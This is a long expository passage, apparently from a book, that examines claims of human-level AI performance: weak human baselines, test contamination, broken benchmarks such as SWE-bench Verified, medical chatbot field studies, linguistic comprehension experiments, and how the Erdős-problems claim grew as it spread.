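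Much of the original claim held up, but GPT-4's reported percentile rank did not. Martínez ran the multiple-choice questions 50 times under various settings, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, against 75.7% in the original study. He had more doubts about the essay score because the graders had departed from the official procedure. But GPT-4 had scored 25 points above Arizona's pass mark, so it could lose quite a few essay points and still pass. Its improvement over GPT-3.5, which had ranked around the 1st percentile of July candidates, was also real.

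### Human baselines that were too low

Martínez could compare GPT-4 with thousands of motivated candidates, but many research benchmarks have compared models with only a few people who had little reason to try hard.

SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks from 2019, came with a human score for each task. By 2023, the human entry had fallen to eighth on the overall leaderboard, and the best programs beat it on six of the ten tasks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from. On BoolQ, a task with yes-or-no questions about a passage, the programs answered the whole test set, while the people answered a random sample of 100 questions, about 3% of it. The people scored 89.0 and the best of the leading programs scored 92.4. With a sample of 100, the 95% margin of error on the human score is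 about six points either way, so the 3.4-point lead could be due to chance.

The people also had worse incentives than the programs' developers. On a reading task called ReCoRD, workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage said that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key marked "true" for whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. Another item's key accepted "mass of the object" as a cause of changes in motion but rejected "the object's mass". Careful readers lose points on such items, while a program can learn the answer key's quirks from thousands of training examples.

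For most of the tasks, the human score came from a majority vote, which favoured people by removing individual slips. A typical worker would have scored lower. Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence didn't show that the programs were "superhuman" or that people were better. The programs had been trained specifically for these tasks. ChatGPT, which the public had just discovered, got only 58.0 on a SuperGLUE task where people scored 100 and random guessing would score about 50.

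To see how common thin baselines are, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, read 101 papers that each introduced a test in which models answer questions about images. They recorded whether each paper included a human score and how its authors had obtained it:

- 52 papers included no human evaluation.
- Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants.
- Only one mentioned a time limit for the people, and only one gave the screen resolution.

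Kang and colleagues point out that this is a gap in documentation, and that the studies themselves may have been careful. So they ran an experiment to test how much the missing details matter. Their 153 participants answered questions drawn from ten of these tests. The image either appeared for 80 milliseconds, which is long enough to get the gist of a scene but too short to look around it, or stayed up until the participant moved on. The question appeared either only after the image or both before and after it.

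People answered 66.9% of questions correctly when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they saw the question first and had unlimited time. Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the first score but only six beat the second. Ordinary human baselines probably vary less than this, because few benchmark designers would show an image for only 80 milliseconds. But even with unlimited viewing time, showing the question first raised human accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, which is enough to reverse many headline claims of human-level performance.

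The experiment also shows that a careful human baseline can be too low. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, the original paper reported human accuracy of 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% at best. They saw the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom on such tests, or labelling their score as limited by the display.

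*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under this standard, developers who compare a model with people should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. Outsiders need these details to recheck the comparison. If a report has no human comparison, the developer should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025. All three included several of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

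### Microsoft's doctors without books

In June 2025, Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system had solved up to 85% of difficult published cases, a rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians" (King and Nori, 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*). The physicians were well qualified but had to work without their usual help.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or program gets two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a disease. One language model holds the case file and reveals only what is requested, and another grades the final diagnosis. Microsoft's system makes a single model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the favoured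 diagnosis and one who objects to wasteful tests.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, OpenAI's o3 model fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered brain scans and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of tests. The panel, also running on o3, first asked the patient about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The system's most accurate version solved 85.5% of the cases, while 21 doctors with a median of 12 years' experience averaged 19.9%. The doctors were all generalists, who would normally send a patient with a rare cancer to a specialist. They also had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or chatbots. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that such artificial conditions leave out the complexity of real practice.

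Nori and colleagues had a decent reason for the ban, because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers. But they could have prevented that and still given the doctors an offline medical library, for instance, and let them consult a specialist who hadn't seen the cases. It's hard to say how much that would have helped. The best of the 21 doctors got 41%, so the average doctor would have needed a very large improvement to reach 85.5%, but a team of specialists might have done far better than a single generalist. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a hospital team.

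A second possible flaw matters less. The program attempted all 304 cases, while the doctors attempted only the 56 most recent. AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56, so the mismatch didn't inflate the gap. Most of the 56 also came out after the models' training ended, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result.

King and Nori wrote in the announcement that the system delivered both higher accuracy and lower testing costs than physicians. That was true of one version, which reached 79.9% accuracy at an average of $2,396 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. But the version that reached 85.5% accuracy cost $7,184 per case, more than twice as much as the doctors. One can defend that version as cheaper per correct diagnosis, at about $8,400 ($7,184 / 0.855) compared with about $14,900 for the doctors ($2,963 / 0.199), but that is a different claim from lower testing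 costs. A reader of the announcement could easily credit one version with the best figures of both.

Microsoft's evidence shows that its system far outperformed unaided generalists on very hard cases. Every patient in the test was seriously ill, so the results don't show how the system handles ordinary patients or how often it raises false alarms. King and Nori acknowledged that the doctors worked without textbooks or colleagues and that the test lacked everyday cases, but they did so well below their opening claim that the system was four times as accurate as the doctors.

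### Leaked answers and broken tests

Even a good human baseline is of little use if the model was trained on the test questions. Declerck and colleagues cite an early example in which researchers tested BART, a 2019 language model, on factual questions that it had to answer from memory. It got 76% right on questions that had appeared in its training data, but below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared there. Part of that drop may be because the model had never encountered the facts it needed, but the single average on a leaderboard did not show the difference.

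With larger models, it is easier to show that questions have leaked than to measure how much the leak helps. Many claims that models surpass experts are based on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 of its questions. For 13.8% of them, they found both a good part of the wording and the correct answer. They also hid one wrong option in each question and asked six models to fill it in. On average, the models reproduced it word for word 14% of the time. That is hard to explain without some exposure to the test, though some wrong options are probably easy to guess.

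The estimate that leaks added about four percentage points to scores is much less secure. It multiplies accuracy by the leak rate and then by a fixed 0.4, so it depends on an assumption about how much a leak helps. Average accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when 100 questions were reworded. But GPT-4o wrote the new versions, which may have been harder, and its own score rose slightly on the most indirect ones. A fair reading is that contamination was real but its effect on these six models' scores is still uncertain.

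The history of SWE-bench Verified shows that a bad test can also make a model look worse than it is. The benchmark contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, which the model has to solve by changing the code. Hidden automatic tests decide whether each change works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had screened out faulty problems from an earlier version, and companies then used it widely to advertise their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

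One reason was contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original problems or fixes from memory. In one problem, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description never mentioned, so a programmer with only the description would have had little chance of passing. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that the setting had been added in about that version, and used it.

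Some tests in that example also have the other fault of rejecting correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a specific function name that the description didn't give, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. The 59.4% figure can mislead if it is reported without the 138-problem denominator, because the 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full 500.

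Suppose a model solves 376 of the 418 problems with sound tests and none of the 82 flawed ones. It scores about 75% on the full set of 500, although it solved 90% of the sound problems. Another model that is no better at programming, but has memorised the fixes for 30 of the flawed problems, would score 81%. The increase would look like progress in programming, even though both models solve 90% of the sound problems, a higher rate than either score. OpenAI found that the best published result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and argued that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

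OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were also broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. By then, the best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models must have been passing a good number of broken tasks. The total score doesn't show whether 80.3% is too high or too low for a particular model.

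These audits are partly reassuring, since OpenAI published evidence against tests on which its own models scored well. They also show that a benchmark's flaws can lower scores as well as raise them, so one has to check which happened before concluding that models are worse than advertised.

### Good scores that don't carry over

A high score may not measure the ability in a test's name, even when the questions are secret and the answer key is correct. In one kind of test, a program is given two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Nobody is making music" contradicts "A man is playing a guitar on stage". Declerck and colleagues describe research in which programs did surprisingly well on such tests when given only the second sentence. The workers who wrote the contradictions had often used words like "nobody", so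 the programs could guess the answer from that word. The programs dated from around 2018, so the finding doesn't show how today's models solve such problems. It does show that the test had poor construct validity, because programs could get credit for reasoning about two sentences when given only one.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that we evaluate a system mainly to predict how it will perform outside the test. A school exam, for example, can be useful in this sense if it predicts who will do well at university. Evaluations of medical chatbots clearly failed by this standard.

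In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios to act out. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

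When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

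In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so users sometimes had no relevant suggestion to choose. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Users also often failed to pick the right suggestion from the ones they got. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

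Bean and colleagues tested whether two kinds of benchmark could have predicted this. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models, and conversations with simulated patients went better than those with real people. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) suggests a reason, which it calls the preformulation gap. Test cases come with the relevant facts already selected, whereas patients describe a jumble of symptoms and worries. Doctors have always had to pick out the relevant facts themselves, and much of the diagnosis happens as they do. In a 1975 study of 80 new patients, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history alone matched the final one in 66 cases.

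The participants in the study by Bean and colleagues were pretending to be ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or press the chatbot harder. The three models were also old by the time the article appeared, and a newer one might ask better questions. The gap of about 60 points is still good evidence that a developer can't infer how well a person will do with a chatbot from how well the chatbot does alone, but it doesn't show what chatbots achieve today.

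An emergency call centre in an American city began using automatic translation for text messages, which its supplier advertised as working in 55 languages. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026, *LLMs in the Real World*) visited the centre in September 2025 and learned that the supplier had given its staff no evaluation data. Two colleagues with them tried the system in their native Arabic and Nepali, and both had trouble. It handled only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, although most local speakers text in Latin letters, and one of the testers didn't know how to use a Devanagari keyboard. The trial was informal and produced no error rates, but it shows how a system could support Nepali and still not work for most of the Nepali speakers who might text for an ambulance.

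### Claims that held up

Several rechecks confirmed part of the original claim. GPT-4 got almost exactly the same multiple-choice score on the bar exam the second time. Six models still beat the people in Kang and colleagues' experiment when those people knew the question and had unlimited time. On Winoground, one of the ten image tests, the new participants scored within two points of the published human score.

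The claims about mathematics are much stronger. In autumn 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had long failed to prove, and computers checked the proofs. Such claims avoid most of the faults in the others. To check a proof by computer, someone writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by permitted rules. For instance, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, adds them to get 2*m* + 2*n*, and rewrites this as 2(*m* + *n*), which is twice a whole number. If any step fails, the program rejects the whole proof, however fluent the accompanying explanation.

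The usual objections to benchmark scores have little force here. The solution to a previously unsolved problem could not have leaked into the training data, although useful ideas from earlier work surely did. The human baseline is specialists who badly wanted the answer and didn't find it, rather than unmotivated workers paid $3.60 an hour. The theorem holds whether or not the model "really" reasoned. A sceptic who thinks that models only imitate the form of an argument has to explain how imitation produced thousands of steps without an error that the checker could detect.

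People still have to do some of the checking. A proof checker confirms the theorem as written, so a mathematician must make sure that the formal statement matches the famous problem. If a formal version of a conjecture about prime numbers accidentally counted 1 as a prime, a valid proof might settle a different and easier question. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so experts can read it. The checker also doesn't establish whether a result is new, which was the difficulty with a 2025 announcement about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it doesn't record how much help people gave.

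A proof of one hard theorem shows that a system can produce such a proof, but not how often it succeeds, because we would also need to know how many other problems it tried and failed to solve. Mathematics also involves more than proving things. *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), a post by a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid, recalls that only seven weeks earlier mathematicians had been saying that AI could execute but not decide direction. The computer-checked proofs show decisively that AI can execute, but they don't show who chose a problem or why it mattered. Still, anyone who continued to think in late 2026 that AI couldn't produce important new mathematics was badly underrating it.

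### What rechecks can't tell us about claims in general

The claims rechecked in this section are not a random sample, so their failures don't show that most claims of human-level performance are false. Researchers spend months on a claim when it is famous or looks wrong, and they have less reason to write a paper confirming a modest one. Suppose companies make 1,000 such claims in a year and 100 are exaggerated. If researchers recheck the 20 that look most suspicious and find 15 exaggerated, the published failure rate is 75%, while the true rate is 10%.

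Rechecks could also miss the most exaggerated claims, because a company that publishes no figures leaves almost nothing to check. Martínez could correct the bar exam percentile because the score and the exam charts were public, and critics could see what the doctors in Microsoft's study lacked because the company described the conditions.

Kang and colleagues partly avoided the problem by examining every paper behind the image tests in one widely available toolkit, whether or not its human score looked odd. Their result is the proportion of those papers that leave out details, not the proportion whose claims are wrong. To estimate the latter, someone would have to list all the human-level claims in a year's worth of model announcements, draw a random sample, and recheck the unsurprising claims as carefully as the surprising ones.

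## Language comprehension tests given to both people and models

Researchers can put the same questions to people and models and count the right answers. The linguist Evelina Leivada and the psychologist Fritz Günther, who helped extend the word "bewitchment" to hype, have run several such experiments with various colleagues. They usually conclude that models understand language less well than people do. Other linguists reran one of the tests and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Both groups publish their questions and data, so readers can see which choices lead to which result.

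### Who deceived Lucy?

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, put 40 yes-or-no questions to seven models and 400 people. Each question follows a sentence or two about people with ordinary first names. In one, the sentence is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The answer is yes, because the second half is the passive form of "Mary deceived Lucy". A reader who loses track of who did what might remember only that Mary was deceived and say no. Knowledge of the world doesn't help, so a model can't answer by recalling facts, as it might on a medical exam.

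The researchers tried to keep the language easy by using common verbs such as "hug" and "cook" and avoiding negation and pronouns. They asked each model every question three times with no limit on answer length, and three more times with an instruction to answer in one word. Each person answered half of the questions, three times each.

Accuracy is the share of right answers. Stability is the share of questions that got the same answer all three times. A model that answers the Lucy question "yes, yes, no" is right two times out of three but unstable, while one that answers "no, no, no" is stable but always wrong. Someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time and would give three matching answers on a quarter of the questions, since three yeses and three noes each have a probability of 1/8.

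People got about 90% of the answers right. ChatGPT-4 got 83%, Falcon and Llama 2 got 66%, and Google's Bard did worse than chance. The models' stability ranged from 66% for Bard to 83% for Falcon, so even Bard's answers weren't random. People's answers were more stable than the models'. Some of the models' mistakes were odd. Told that John had read to himself, Anthony and Franck, Gemini didn't answer whether anyone had read to Franck, partly on the grounds that the prompt didn't specify what John was reading.

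Dentella and colleagues report that the models as a group performed at chance, but this result averages seven different systems that people use individually. They anticipated this objection and compared ChatGPT-4, the best model, with the 51 people who made no mistakes. Because the researchers chose these people for their perfect scores, a model that gets a single answer wrong does worse than they did. The number of the 400 people who scored below 83% would be more informative.

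### Should people be allowed to reread?

In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same English questions to 120 new people. Half saw the statement and question together and got 85.2% right. The other half saw the statement first, couldn't go back to it when they reached the question, and got 73.0% right. An earlier version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), reports 81% for GPT-4's one-word answers and 76% for Falcon's. GPT-4's score was therefore between those of the two groups of people. Each model score comes from 120 answers, so its margin of error is at least seven points. GPT-4's four-point deficit against the people who could reread could easily be chance, as could Falcon's three-point lead over those who couldn't.

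Rakshit and colleagues prefer the version without rereading because listeners in a conversation can't replay what they heard, and readers mostly reread when they have failed to understand. In their view, someone who scans back and forth between a question and a text is solving a puzzle. Leivada and colleagues objected that relying on memory handicaps only the people, and Rakshit and colleagues accept that the models could look back at the whole text.

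Leivada and colleagues seem to be right if the aim is to compare how much people and models get out of a written text, since a person reading a contract can look at it again. But people scored 12 points lower when the sentences disappeared, which casts doubt on the original study's description of the questions as about as simple as language gets. If people understood these sentences effortlessly, they probably wouldn't do so much worse without them in view.

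Even the people who could reread did about five points worse than the original participants. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that the original score included two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, but Dentella and colleagues write that they left the checks out of the analysis. The checks were about 5% of the trials, so if everyone passed them, counting them would raise the score only from 85.2% to 85.9% (0.95 × 85.2 + 5). Two groups of people can apparently differ by several points on the same questions, about as much as people and GPT-4 do.

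The answer key is also debatable. In one item, Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly, and the question is whether Molly was kissed. The keyed answer is no, but people who kiss someone often get a kiss back, and the sentence doesn't rule that out. Rakshit and colleagues count 40% of the questions as being about actions that people often return. People, Bard and Gemini all made more mistakes on these questions. Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that some people might read "kiss" as mutual, but they kept "no" as the right answer.

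Rakshit and colleagues also asked 350 people to judge the models' 840 free-length answers. They counted an original marking as a mistake only if at least 80% of the raters disagreed with it. By that rule, 191 answers that Dentella and colleagues had marked wrong were right, and 54 that they had marked right were wrong. The net change would raise the models' average by about 16 percentage points. One of the answers marked wrong was Falcon's statement that Molly had laughed at Andrew, which exactly matched the answer key. Other cases are less clear, and people like the raters get 15% to 27% of these questions wrong, so the majority's judgment can be wrong too.

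The argument about rereading hardly matters for newer models. In December 2025, Rakshit and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-5 and o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. Both answered every question correctly and outscored even the people who could reread. The questions had been online for some time, so memorization may have helped, and a version with new names and verbs would show how much. Still, the 2024 scores can't support claims about current models.

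### The same questions in 12 languages

In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) had linguists translate the 40 questions into 11 more languages. They tested 40 native speakers of each language, 480 people in all, and three models, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered every question 40 times in each language, so it gave as many answers as the 40 people did. Both people and models had to answer in one word, because models had done better that way in the earlier study.

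The accuracy figures below are estimates that adjust for differences between questions and between participants:

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

People did significantly better than the models in 34 of the 36 comparisons (three models in each of 12 languages). GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian did about as well as people. Some of the 34 differences were small. In English, Grok-3 trailed people by three points, or roughly one question in 40. The English human baseline now has four values for essentially the same questions: 73%, 85%, 90% and 94%. The last figure isn't strictly comparable with the others because of the statistical adjustment, but Grok-3, at 91%, would appear to outperform people if compared with any of the other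 three.

The earlier finding that models are less stable than people changed more and didn't hold for two of these three models. Grok-3 was more stable than people in nine languages and about equal in the other three. DeepSeek-V3 was more stable in seven and less stable only in Greek. GPT-4o was still less stable than people in most languages.

DeepSeek-V3 was right only about half the time in Japanese, yet its answers were more stable than those of the Japanese speakers. It can't have been guessing, because a guesser would rarely get the same result three times in a row. It must have got many questions wrong every time, so its stability was not much of an advantage. The right answer to half the questions is "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would score 50% without following the sentences. A model that got those questions right but said "unclear" whenever the right answer was "no"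 would also score 50%, because Moskvina and colleagues marked "unclear" as wrong. That model would have followed the sentences without assuming that anything they left out hadn't happened. We can't tell from the average whether DeepSeek-V3 did either of these things.

English was not the best language for any of the models. It ranked sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3, and all three models did better in languages whose vocabulary is closer to that of Spanish. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that the way models split words into tokens may suit some languages better than others, though with only 12 languages it is hard to separate this from the effects of script and training data. A report that GPT-4o matches people in Spanish would have been a very poor guide to how well it answered the same questions in Japanese.

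### If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven

The answer key matters even more in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 313 people and 25 models on sentences with "if" in English, Catalan, Italian and Spanish. The models, run in October and November 2025, included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In one item, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but nobody has mowed it. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got €50, and the expected answer is no. In another item, John is not hungry, and Mary says that if he is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. The question is whether there is pizza in the oven, and the expected answer is yes. Linguists call this second remark a biscuit conditional, after an example by the philosopher J. L. Austin about biscuits on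 a sideboard.

In classical logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false:

*p* → *q* is equivalent to (not *p*) or *q*

When *p* is false, the whole sentence is true whether or not *q* is. Nobody mowed the lawn, so Mary's promise doesn't settle whether Paul got €50, since he could have got it for something else, such as cooking dinner. John isn't hungry, so her other remark doesn't settle whether there is any pizza. A strict logician would say that the answer doesn't follow in either case, and would lose the points for both questions.

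The answer key counts a response as correct if it matches what listeners normally take a speaker to mean. Listeners hear Mary's promise as "only if Paul mows the lawn". They also assume that what is in the oven doesn't depend on whether John is hungry, and that Mary mentions his hunger because it is why he might want to know.

People gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time on questions like the one about the lawn, but only 57% of the time on the biscuit questions, so 43% of their biscuit answers were marked wrong. Twelve of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to the logical reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11% on the lawn questions and 3% on the biscuit questions. Eight others treated every "if" as "only if". One of them, Llama 3.3, scored 97% on the lawn questions and 17% on the biscuit questions. When the "if" part was true and the context settled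 the answer, models did as well as people.

Morosi and colleagues therefore use "accuracy" to mean agreement with one expected human reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less human-like than the participants, but calling it less accurate is misleading, because its answers were correct by the standard of a logic textbook. A high score wouldn't have made it human-like either. People gave the biscuit reading 57% of the time, so a model that always gave it would score 100% but differ from people by 43 points. Falcon 7B, a small older model, came fairly close to the human rate at 47%, but it tended to say yes to everything.

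The pattern across the two types of question is better evidence than the scores. People treated the lawn and pizza questions differently, while most models applied one rule to both. This difference in how they interpret language can matter in practice. A guest who asks whether there is any food wants to hear about the pizza, but someone checking an insurance policy may be better off with a model that doesn't read "if" as "only if".

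The expected "no" about Paul's money is also ambiguous. It could mean that he didn't get the money, or only that Mary's words don't show that he did. Some of the 88% may have meant the second, and so reasoned more like the strict logician than the study assumes.

Models lost a point on the 2024 kissing question for guessing that Molly had been kissed back, but lost a point on the 2026 pizza question for not inferring the pizza. Leivada and Günther worked on both studies. Each answer key is defensible, and knowing when to infer more than a sentence states may be the skill that people have and models lack. But the two results can't be combined as evidence that models are simply less accurate, because a consistently literal model would do well on one test and badly on the other.

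### Asking about grammar or measuring surprise

An earlier dispute was about whether to ask models questions at all. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked models whether English sentences were grammatically correct. The answers were only slightly better than chance, kept changing, and leaned towards yes. Jennifer Hu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such questions test a model's ability to talk about grammar, and that a better method is to look at the probabilities it gives to sentences. They used minimal pairs, which are two sentences that are identical except for one grammatical difference, and checked which was more surprising to the model. Surprisal is

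*S* = −log₂ *P*

where *P* is the probability of the words. If a model gives "cold water" a probability of 0.1 after "a glass of", the surprisal is about 3.3. If it gives "water cold" a probability of 0.0001, the surprisal is about 13.3. Every extra point means that the words are half as likely. On this measure, Hu and colleagues found that models agreed with people's judgements of grammar.

*Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) objected that applying different standards to people and models overestimates the models. Choosing between two sentences can be much easier than judging one. If half the sentences in a test were ungrammatical, a teacher who passed every sentence but slightly preferred the grammatical ones would be right 50% of the time. If she were instead asked which sentence she preferred in each pair, she would be right every time. Both scores describe her knowledge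 of grammar, but only the first is comparable with the score of a colleague who also passed or failed each sentence separately.

The comprehension questions produced a similar split. Llama 2 often answered them wrongly, but Rakshit and colleagues found that it gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on all 40, which suggests a competence that its replies didn't show.

Leivada and colleagues later tested whether high surprisal specifically indicates bad grammar. They gave eight models 50 sets of sentences that differed in their last words, such as a glass of "cold water", "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". On average, all eight assigned higher surprisal to endings like "cold laptops" than to scrambled ones like "water cold", although the grammar of the former was fine. Seven assigned about the same surprisal to endings like "cold tears" as to the scrambled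 ones, and one assigned more. So high surprisal doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical. This is less of a problem for Hu and colleagues' comparison of carefully matched pairs. "Cold water" and "water cold", for example, contain the same words, so any difference in surprisal comes from their order. Leivada and colleagues still conclude that models can distinguish well-formed from ill-formed language to a good degree.

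A model can also be more accurate than people on grammar questions while answering less like them. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, compared ChatGPT-4's answers from September 2023 with those of 80 people. ChatGPT-4 was right 80% of the time and people 76%. But its whole advantage came from the grammatical sentences, where it scored 93.5%. Half the sentences were ungrammatical, so it must have scored only about 66% on those. It also changed its answer slightly more often, on 12.5% of repetitions against 9.6% for people. They conclude in their subtitle that larger models still don't comprehend language on a par with humans, which a reader probably wouldn't guess from the overall scores alone.

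People can also disagree with the linguists who write the answer key. "Dogs dogs dog dogs" is grammatical, because "dog" can be a verb meaning to follow, but Goldberg and colleagues' participants rated its grammaticality at an average of 2.08 out of 7. They gave 4.85 to "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to work out what it means. GPT-3 misjudged both sentences according to the key, but agreed with the participants. Dentella and colleagues would reply that people can see their mistake once they think about it. That may be true, but then the human baseline is what people could do after reflection, which these ratings don't measure.

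### Performance without beliefs

None of these experiments included a model released in 2026, so the scores are for systems that companies have since replaced. The experiments also didn't measure what anyone thought the models could do. Dentella and colleagues write that society and science currently define the role of language models by inflated ideas of the models' linguistic abilities. They measured those abilities but didn't ask the 400 participants how many questions they expected ChatGPT-4 to get right.

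One more question at the end of the session, asking participants to guess the model's score, would have measured their beliefs about its performance. A guess of 95% would have been 12 points too high for ChatGPT-4, which scored 83%, but five points too low for GPT-5, which scored 100% two years later.

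## How capability claims spread from laboratories to the public

A participant who guessed that ChatGPT-4 would get 95% of the comprehension questions right probably wouldn't have based the guess on a test. Most people learn what a model can do from a headline, a post or a salesperson, usually after several people have rewritten the result. The researchers who run a test know its conditions, its comparison group and the questions the model got wrong. The abstract has room for only one or two numbers. The company's announcement opens with the most favorable comparison, as Microsoft's did, mentioning only much further down that the doctors had worked without textbooks. A journalist then writes a headline, other people share it without the article, and a buyer or voter may end up with little more than the word "human-level".

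The last person to hear a capability claim can be badly misinformed even if nobody who passed it on lied. In October 2025, the wording of one claim changed in public within days, so we can trace most of the steps.

### The ten "unsolved" problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects them. At the end of October 2025, it listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 of them "open". Bloom uses that label for any problem whose solution he doesn't know of, so an "open" problem may already have been solved.

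The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page for problem 339, and it found a published solution on the first try. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, and the two used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

The first public descriptions of GPT-5's work on the Erdős problems were accurate. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes an early post that credited GPT-5 with handling problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". Sellke then wrote that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and added that they had been open for decades.

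Unlike Sellke's phrase, which described a website, Weil's described the state of mathematics. The words "found solutions" also helped the claim spread, because they can mean either working out solutions or coming across them in a library. The Decoder points out that another OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, used the phrase even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed.

Bloom replied that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it "embarrassing". Nusca reported in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) that Weil's post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised. The correction also changed as it spread, with The Decoder reporting that Bloom called the claim a "misinterpretation", a milder charge than the "misrepresentation" in other reports.

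Some of the criticism then went too far in the other direction. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025), Parmy Olson wrote that the model had simply "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 to search the internet for existing solutions, and it had given them references. They describe the search in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), and some of it was hard:

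- The paper that settles problem 515 proves something more general in different vocabulary, and mentions neither Erdős nor his question.
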